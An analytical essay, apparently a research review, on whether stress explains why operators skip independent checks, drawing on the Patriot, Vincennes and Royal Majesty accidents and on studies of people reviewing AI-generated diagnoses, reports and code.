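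The Patriot crew did make a check, but it was hardly independent, because Patriot's software already treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. Another missing reply added little, like the gas operator's second screen, which showed the same pressure reading. The Tornado's crew didn't know that their IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply.

The battery had few other sources of information. It lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all the coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have disabled both forms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked a shared picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the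 Tornado as friendly.

The crew could also have waited, and the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting was dangerous because the object on the screen might have been a missile aimed at them. C, in the rule for when a check is worth making, would have to include the chance of being killed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

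In the Tornado case, the crew therefore seems to have lacked a way to check the output rather than to have skipped a check. The crew may well have been frightened, but a calm crew with the same screen, training and equipment might also have fired. The definition of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues use requires contrary evidence the operator could have recognised, so it would be hard to apply the term here.

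### Two batteries that agreed

Eleven days later, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that after the first accident, units had kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. The system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, a false report that investigators later attributed to radar interference.

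People did compare reports before this launch. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one battery reported a missile to the command centre and, seconds later, another did too. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

Two reports are much more reliable than one only if their errors have different causes. Suppose each battery reports a false missile in one case out of a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case out of 10,000. If the same interference always causes the error in both, both will be wrong in one case out of a hundred, and the second report will have increased confidence without making a false alarm any less likely. The batteries used the same kind of radar and the same classification logic, so their errors were probably far from independent.

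The officer directing the engagement then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says this officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying the launchers caused one of them to fire. The Washington Post says the command centre ordered a launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as saying the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better.

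Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment. If the officer forgot, stress may be a more plausible cause here than anywhere else in the two accidents, but that would be a failure of memory, not attentional narrowing.

### Why the crews trusted the classification

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 times during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate matters. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so about 31% of its missile warnings would be wrong.

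The crews had little reason to suspect a misclassification. Hawley reported in 2007 that operational tests had revealed misclassifications, but that this information was left out of operator training. The organisation's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Crews who think the chance of a wrong output is nearly zero will see little point in checking, however calm they are.

Lack of practice may also have made checking harder. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

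The general who asked Hawley to study the accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The gas operator's night was similar, and panic probably had some effect. But Hawley reports that some of the same kinds of incident had occurred in operational tests before the war, and still occurred in tests years afterwards, especially when events departed from the script. Tests can be stressful, but nobody taking part expects an enemy missile to kill them. The tests therefore suggest that poor preparation can produce these errors without mortal danger, though they don't show how much danger adds to the risk of error.

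### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. The ship was fighting armed small boats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from a shared civilian and military airfield. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes, which makes the case unusually informative.

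The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner accurately and recorded its civilian IFF code. But an operator using a separate IFF display reported a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He may have picked up a signal from another aircraft at the airfield, because he had aimed his equipment there and it didn't follow the airliner automatically. Someone then labelled the track "F-14" on the large shared screen. The Navy had never claimed that Aegis could identify aircraft types, so the mistaken identity came from people rather than an automated classification.

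The airliner climbed steadily throughout its flight, but in the last minute before launch the captain heard that it was descending towards the ship. One operator later remembered it descending from 12,000 feet at 25 nautical miles away to 7,800 feet at 10 miles, but the system had recorded a climb from 8,400 to 12,950 feet between those points.

These memories may not be fully reliable. Several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet before or during the launch, but the system didn't show that figure until a missile had hit the airliner and the plane was falling. They may have seen a real reading and later remembered it as earlier than it was. An error in timing can't easily explain the reports of a descent before the launch, which several people recalled hearing and the captain gave as one of his reasons for firing.

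The correct altitude was easy to find on individual consoles, which, unlike the large screens, showed it as it changed. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had a readout directly in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without checking the display. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The captain was concentrating on the small boats, and he usually relied on his operators to read the consoles.

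The captain had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire, and the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before that decision. Lack of time better explains why the crew couldn't resolve everything than why the adviser didn't look at the altitude, since a glance at it takes a second or two.

### A hypothesis that used many cues

Two medical specialists who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects or misperceives information that doesn't fit. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, attributed the false reports to this, along with fatigue, stress and the tension of combat.

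The crew had many cues. The captain considered the recent arrival of F-14s at the airfield, a warning about possible attacks over the holiday weekend, the supposed military code, the aircraft's failure to answer radio calls, and its position a few miles off the centre of the air corridor. Most of this information seemed to fit an attack. The crew's error is better described as tunneling on a hypothesis, since they used many sources but neglected the one that could have corrected the report of a descent.

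The captain's own attention fits Easterbrook's account better. He gave priority to the boats, which he considered the most immediate danger, and learned about the aircraft mainly from others. But this may have been a deliberate division of labour. Before the battle he had put his best air-defence officer beside him so that he could rely on that officer's advice.

The Vincennes case is a counterexample to the claim that people under stress simply accept what a machine displays. The investigators concluded that if the captain had used only the information from his combat system, he might not have fired. But part of the causal chain still applies if a ready-made answer can come from a source other than the display. Here it came from colleagues, one of whom was eventually shouting, and the neglected independent source was the machine. An instruction to rely less on automation would have made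 things worse.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, offers a rough comparison. Its crew also tracked the airliner. Some of them identified it as a civilian flight, and its captain decided it wasn't a threat. Sides wasn't in the gun battle, so its crew were probably calmer. But they also had less reason to suspect an attack, because the airliner wasn't heading towards them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stress.

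Even the altitude error's effect on the decision to fire is uncertain. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

A more recent case shows that people can also be slow to act on contrary information they receive without asking for it. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American jet for a missile and shot it down. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible mistake spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A skipped check can't explain that delay. The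 watch captain may have been focusing too narrowly on the threat of a missile attack, or may have been unsure what was happening.

### The Royal Majesty

Checks can also lapse when nothing frightening is happening. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, and within about an hour the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report, the receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The receiver's display showed the change only as a few small letters. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions.

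About 34 hours after the cable failed, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The bridge had a working Loran-C receiver, which calculated position from land-based radio signals, independently of the satellite receiver. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, so they had more than thirty chances to compare the two receivers' positions. They treated Loran-C as a backup in case the satellite receiver failed, and they didn't use it because they didn't notice the failure.

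Near the coast they had other chances to discover the error. The chief officer expected to pass a particular buoy, saw a radar echo about where it should have been, and mistook a different buoy for it. People on Vincennes also fitted ambiguous evidence to what they already believed, but the chief officer was on a routine watch and not under attack.

For most of the voyage, the crew had plenty of time to check and no emergency to narrow their attention. A better explanation is the feedback loop that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, in which each apparent success makes the next check seem less necessary. The same loop could also have affected the Patriot crews and would have left them equally trusting in their minute of panic.

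### Pilots and operators who persist

Researchers can record where people look in a simulator, which accident investigators usually can't do after a crash. In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of twenty airline pilots flying a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the indicators of what the automation was doing. They often didn't verify the settings they had chosen or notice when the automation changed mode. Sometimes they looked at the indicator but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft. Like the people who missed engine failures in the 1993 experiment, these pilots faced no special threat.

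Frédéric Dehais and his colleagues studied what happens when an automated system's actions conflict with its operator's goal. In their experiment, operators used a ground robot to find and identify a target. Partway through, the robot's battery ran low and it automatically began returning to base. Many operators kept trying to steer it back to the target. They kept looking at the view of the target area and neglected the indicators that would have explained the robot's behaviour.

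In a 2011 paper, Dehais, Mickaël Causse and Sébastien Tremblay tested a remedy that briefly replaced the display holding the operator's attention with an explanation of the problem. Operators who had this help were better at abandoning the target and letting the robot return. Because the display was gone, the explanation didn't have to compete with it for attention, as an extra alarm would have.

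The result suggests that many of these operators could still understand the situation once something broke their focus. It fits tunneling better than a general loss of mental capacity, although the explanation also gave them information in a convenient form, which may have helped by itself. Heart-rate measurements in this line of research suggest that the conflict raised arousal but, as with weapon focus, the same event might have caused both the arousal and the persistence.

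The remedy would also have to remove whatever is misleading the operator. Hiding the leak message from the gas operator for a few seconds and showing her both flow readings might help. On the Vincennes, the problem was an idea that people were repeating to each other, and blanking a screen might have hidden the correct altitude.

### Are these labels only hindsight?

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "complacency" often replace one label with another instead of explaining what happened, and are hard to prove wrong. An investigator might say that a crew ran aground because they were complacent, then cite the grounding as evidence of their complacency. One can make the same objection to "tunneling", since after an accident it is easy to see which source deserved attention.

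The military inquiries relied heavily on judgement. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this obvious hindsight bias. In the Vincennes case, Crist censured the air-threat adviser for not verifying what he told the captain. Crowe replied that nobody can double-check every report in the heat of battle, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. But Crowe also thought officers should confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, just before the captain fires.

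Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended these concepts in a 2008 paper on situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can define and measure the concepts separately from the outcome, and that a large body of experiments supports them. For instance, a researcher can measure complacency without knowing whether the person failed, by working out beforehand how often she ought to sample a display and then recording how often she does.

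This is a good reply where such records exist. In the spacecraft experiments, Manzey and his colleagues knew which readings a full check required before they knew who would accept the wrong diagnosis. The reply is less convincing for accidents. Investigators couldn't recover the console actions of the Vincennes captain or his air-threat adviser, so the claim that the adviser didn't look at the altitude rests largely on his own testimony. The Royal Majesty is a clearer case because comparing positions from independent sources was ordinary good practice at sea long before the ship ran aground.

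Even a standard set beforehand depends on what the crew should have expected. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft and vessels 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. On those figures, suspecting an attack was reasonable. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area's air traffic control in a single week that July, so an aircraft chosen at random would very probably have been civilian. The crew had reasons to suspect this particular aircraft, but some of those reasons came from a mistaken code and an altitude that nobody had checked.

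## Does the explanation hold for people who review AI outputs?

Many people now decide at work whether to accept AI outputs, such as diagnoses, reports or code. Like the gas operator, they see a finished answer and are supposed to compare it with other evidence. But most of them are not in an emergency, so an explanation based on acute stress may apply to few of them, even if they skip checks just as often.

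### How a reviewer differs from an operator

The table compares typical cases, and there are exceptions to all of them.

| Person | Under threat? | Independent source | Cost of consulting it | Does the output include reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas operator | Yes | Two flow gauges | Twenty seconds | No |
| Doctor reviewing a diagnosis | Sometimes | The patient, scans and test results | Seconds to hours | Often |
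| Person reviewing a report | Rarely | The original documents or data | Minutes for each claim | Yes, often with citations |
| Programmer reviewing code | Rarely | The requirements and her own tests | Minutes to hours | Usually, in comments and summaries |
| Person approving an agent's action | Rarely | The files or accounts that the action would change | Varies, and may be unclear | Sometimes only a command |

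McGrath's definition of stress could fit a doctor in a crowded emergency department or a programmer repairing a hospital's booking system at night. But a programmer reviewing an ordinary change can leave it until later without causing harm. Some AI tools make it harder to pause. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a voice-based system that makes suggestions while the doctor is still gathering information, so she has to judge them during the conversation.

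A reviewer may also find it hard to tell which sources are independent. Citations in an AI-written report look like independent evidence, but they can be wrong too. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers needed to look for the cases in a legal database, because rereading the citations would not have helped. Some programmers ask the agent that wrote the code to check it. This can catch slips, but the agent may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

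Checking often takes a reviewer much longer than the operator's twenty seconds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, cites research in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from Copilot, a coding assistant. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this frustrating and ineffective. Evidently, a shortage of time doesn't always make people drop the less important checks, even when checking only a few answers would work better.

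People who approve an agent's actions may not know what to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains. The user could read the script first, but nothing in the request prompts her to do so.

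Users can stop checking an agent's actions without any attentional narrowing. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Someone who turns off the requests skips every later check, even when calm. People who leave the requests on may still approve them without much thought. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, suggests that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

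### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) also tested time pressure in its experiment with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

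Researchers often measure how far a person moves towards advice by calculating the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40% and 1 if she had switched to 60%. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way on average, although moving about halfway is generally reasonable when good advice is independent of one's own estimate.

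For their main comparison, they used a version that always falls between 0 and 1:

weight = size of the change ÷ (size of the change + distance left between the final estimate and the advice)

In the example this is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), which is also 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). The change is small in practice. If the pathologist's first estimate is 20 points from the AI's, she moves 10.8 points toward it instead of 9.6.

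This version of the formula doesn't account for the direction of the change, so the weight can also rise when people are merely less consistent. Suppose two pathologists both start at 40%, ignore the AI's 60%, and two weeks later estimate 35% and 45%. Their average weight is 0.21. If a deadline made them less consistent, they might estimate 30% and 50% instead, which would raise their average weight to 0.38 even though the AI still hadn't influenced them.

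Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression that takes direction into account. With the countdown, the coefficient for the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the coefficient for the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. These changes make a real increase in reliance on the AI more likely. But if the countdown made the first estimates less consistent, the regression would also tend to give them less weight, so the true increase could be smaller than the coefficients suggest.

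Greater agreement with the AI didn't lead to more wrong decisions. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a DNA test requires. Both with and without the countdown, experts replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the larger error as more severe automation bias, but the comparison rests on 19 cases in each condition, and they didn't test the difference for significance.

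The experts may also have been right to rely on the AI more when they had less time. Under the countdown, their average error was 12.2 points with the AI and 15.3 points alone. Their error with the AI under the countdown was also lower than the 13.6 points they averaged alone without a countdown.

The experiment shows that people agreed somewhat more with an AI system under time pressure, but it doesn't show that they checked less. Participants could check the AI's estimate against the tissue image, which was on the same screen and could be enlarged, but the researchers didn't record what people looked at. A pathologist might have moved closer to the AI's estimate because she examined fewer cells, or because she examined just as many and had less confidence in her own impression. The researchers also didn't measure arousal, so the result can't show whether the countdown frightened anyone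 or only left them with less time.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, already bases its discussion of time pressure on earlier work by the same group, which it labels strong evidence. The guide notes that the setting was pathology rather than software review. A pathologist makes one visual estimate from one image, while a programmer may have to follow a change through several files, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

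### Programmers who checked the wrong thing

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what reviewers checked. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

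One task was to calculate what a customer owed. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| What happened | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
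| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only 6 of the 43 failures occurred because the participant made no extra check. In the spacecraft experiments, too, many students opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. But those students knew which readings to open, as the gas operator does. A programmer has to think of the refund test before she can run it. If she doesn't, it would be misleading to say that she gave it low priority. Programming skill seems to matter here. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

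Participants wore a watch that recorded their heart and breathing, and these measures didn't distinguish the tasks where they fixed the defect from those where they missed it. This is only weak evidence against the stress explanation, because nobody had put the participants under stress and an average over a whole task could hide a brief rise in arousal. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Part of that difference is the time needed to repair a defect, so it doesn't establish that haste caused the misses.

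In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confident reviewers have little reason to look further. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task where the automatic tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The visible failure may have helped by making participants less confident. Only six people had the correct task in between, but the pattern resembles the feedback loop that Parasuraman and Manzey describe.

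The study's evidence about time pressure comes from interviews with 12 other people who used AI regularly. Some deliberately checked less. One admitted to accepting lower quality when rushing because the task just had to get done, and others saved their effort for work that mattered more. The rule for when a check is worth making predicts this. Another participant described a less deliberate change, saying "If I am really busy, I might not even realize" it was happening. This fits attentional narrowing better because the person skips the check without deciding to, but it could also be habit. These accounts were memories of everyday work, and people have difficulty reporting how often they fail to notice something.

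*Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) found similar behaviour at hackathons, events where teams build software against a deadline. Under pressure, participants who preferred to review AI-written code in small pieces accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. They had to build, debug and present in the same few hours, so a shortage of time could explain the change without any attentional narrowing.

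### Wrong advice in calm conditions

Reviewers also accept wrong outputs when nobody has tried to put the reviewers under stress. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

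| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The gap in reasoning scores is 11.6 points across all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the gap in those cases would be about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, roughly 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who saw the errors may have been larger still.

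The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, could use conventional resources and were not treating real patients. Both groups had the same time limit, so the limit alone can't explain the gap, although it may have made the errors harder to catch. The scores don't show whether physicians who went wrong had failed to look anything up (weak automation bias) or had looked and deferred to ChatGPT anyway (strong automation bias).

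The effect can be much larger when the task is visual. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The mammogram was the independent source, and the task was to read it, so the effort of opening a source can't explain these errors.

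Bad AI advice does less harm in some settings. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) uses a "stress test" that gives people bad advice but does not put them under psychological stress. Misleading AI lowered the share of correct decisions from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts, but only from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that model answers helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased answers sharply reduced the benefit.

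In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied lay people answering 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Unaided, people got 28.4% right. When they could see the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they got 38.3% right, about the same as the model alone. The help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, the 5.3-point gain was not statistically significant.

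Xu and colleagues see this as a sign of overreliance. These figures don't fully support that conclusion, because a wrong answer would seldom help even someone who checked it carefully. If people had relied on the model too much, we would expect them to do worse than before on the questions it got wrong, and on average they didn't. The researchers' analysis of individual answers is more persuasive. It suggests that wrong suggestions sometimes distracted people, especially on tedious tasks, where they used the suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

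Like the people who missed engine failures in the 1993 experiment, these reviewers made mistakes without being under any special threat. But the AI's errors were unusually common, affecting 30% of the later mammograms and half of one group's written cases. Someone whose AI system is wrong once in several hundred cases has less reason to check it and may be less likely to notice an error.

### Does a long text load memory more than a gauge?

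A person reviewing a ten-page report has more to keep track of than the gas operator does. She has to hold each claim in mind while she finds the passage that supports it and compares the two. Shields and colleagues found that stress harmed working memory mainly under high load, so a stressed reviewer might have more trouble with the report than the operator has with her gauges.

A reviewer also learns less from each check of a report, because checking one claim reveals almost nothing about the next. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, one of which is wrong. A reviewer who checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding the error. If she has time for only two, the chance falls to 10%. Even if she checks several claims carefully and her memory works perfectly, she could still approve a report that contains an error.

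Long outputs may also discourage checking by seeming complete. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants planned events using an AI system whose answers left out some information. They seldom verified the answers, which suggests they hadn't noticed the omissions. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that fluent, confident text and expert-looking citations lead people to mistake polish for accuracy. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found that none of the studies it reviewed had directly tested whether fluent AI text makes automation bias worse.

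Reasons in the output can help a reviewer too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that a plain-language explanation can help a physician verify a diagnosis. For example, if the explanation mentions a shadow in the left lung, she knows where to look on the scan. But Romeo and Conti report that explanations often fail to improve accuracy and can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. An explanation is probably most useful when it directs people to evidence they can examine themselves.

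A reviewer can usually reduce how much she has to remember. The report stays on the screen, so she can reread a claim, put the source beside it, write down what she has found or ask a colleague. She then has to remember little more than the gas operator does. Long text therefore seems likely to overload a reviewer mainly when she also has a deadline or has to keep switching between tasks.

### Which links hold for AI review?

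The chain from stress to skipped checks has several links, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Link | Verdict for AI review |
|---|---|
| The reviewer is under acute stress | Doubtful for most reviewers |
| The output offers a ready-made answer that people tend to accept | Supported |
| Independent sources take more effort and get lower priority | Supported |
| Stress makes the reviewer drop those sources | Plausible but untested |
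| Stress weakens working memory, so the comparison fails | Plausible but untested |
| The reviewer accepts the output without an adequate comparison | Supported, including without stress |

Reviewers report strain, but much of it builds up over days or weeks. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that AI has increased the burden on people who review code, and traces a path from this burden to fatigue and then to shallow or missed reviews. *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also connects the burden of verifying AI-written code with stress and fatigue. In these cases checking contributes to the strain, whereas in the original explanation the stress comes first. An employer who demands more checks after errors are missed could therefore make the problem worse.

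There is good evidence that people are drawn to ready-made answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost stopped people from saying they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. Putting money at stake did not significantly change this effect. When no money was at stake, people with the AI advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

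Most of the evidence on effort is self-reported. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who program with AI, 73% said they ran the code and looked at the result. Fewer said they used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately (27%), read every line before running the code (25%), or had someone else review it (21%). Those who read carefully reported accepting faulty code less often, although a survey can't show that careful reading was the reason. People seem to favour quick checks, but *Beyond Productivity* (2026) cites research in which people who knew that an AI had written some code put more effort into inspecting it, so reviewers don't always give checking low priority.

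Whether stress makes reviewers drop sources is the least certain link, and some evidence suggests the opposite. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes interviews with software practitioners who were anxious about being held accountable for AI-written work. Their anxiety made them check more, and one described going through results line by line. But their worry was ongoing, unlike the acute stress of an emergency, and it concerned the very errors that checking would catch. Someone afraid of missing a deadline might well behave differently.

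Experiments could settle this, but most have not measured what people check before deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts studies of AI errors by whether they focused on scepticism, verification or reliance. The reliance studies typically measured only whether people accepted the answer. Dissanayake and colleagues logged people's checks but did not vary stress or time.

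Code review would be a convenient setting for studying how acute stress affects the checking of AI outputs, because the software can record every file a programmer opens and every test she runs. Fear of being questioned about errors would make a poor stressor, because it would also give the programmer more reason to check. A threat unrelated to the code, such as an unpredictable shock, would avoid that problem.
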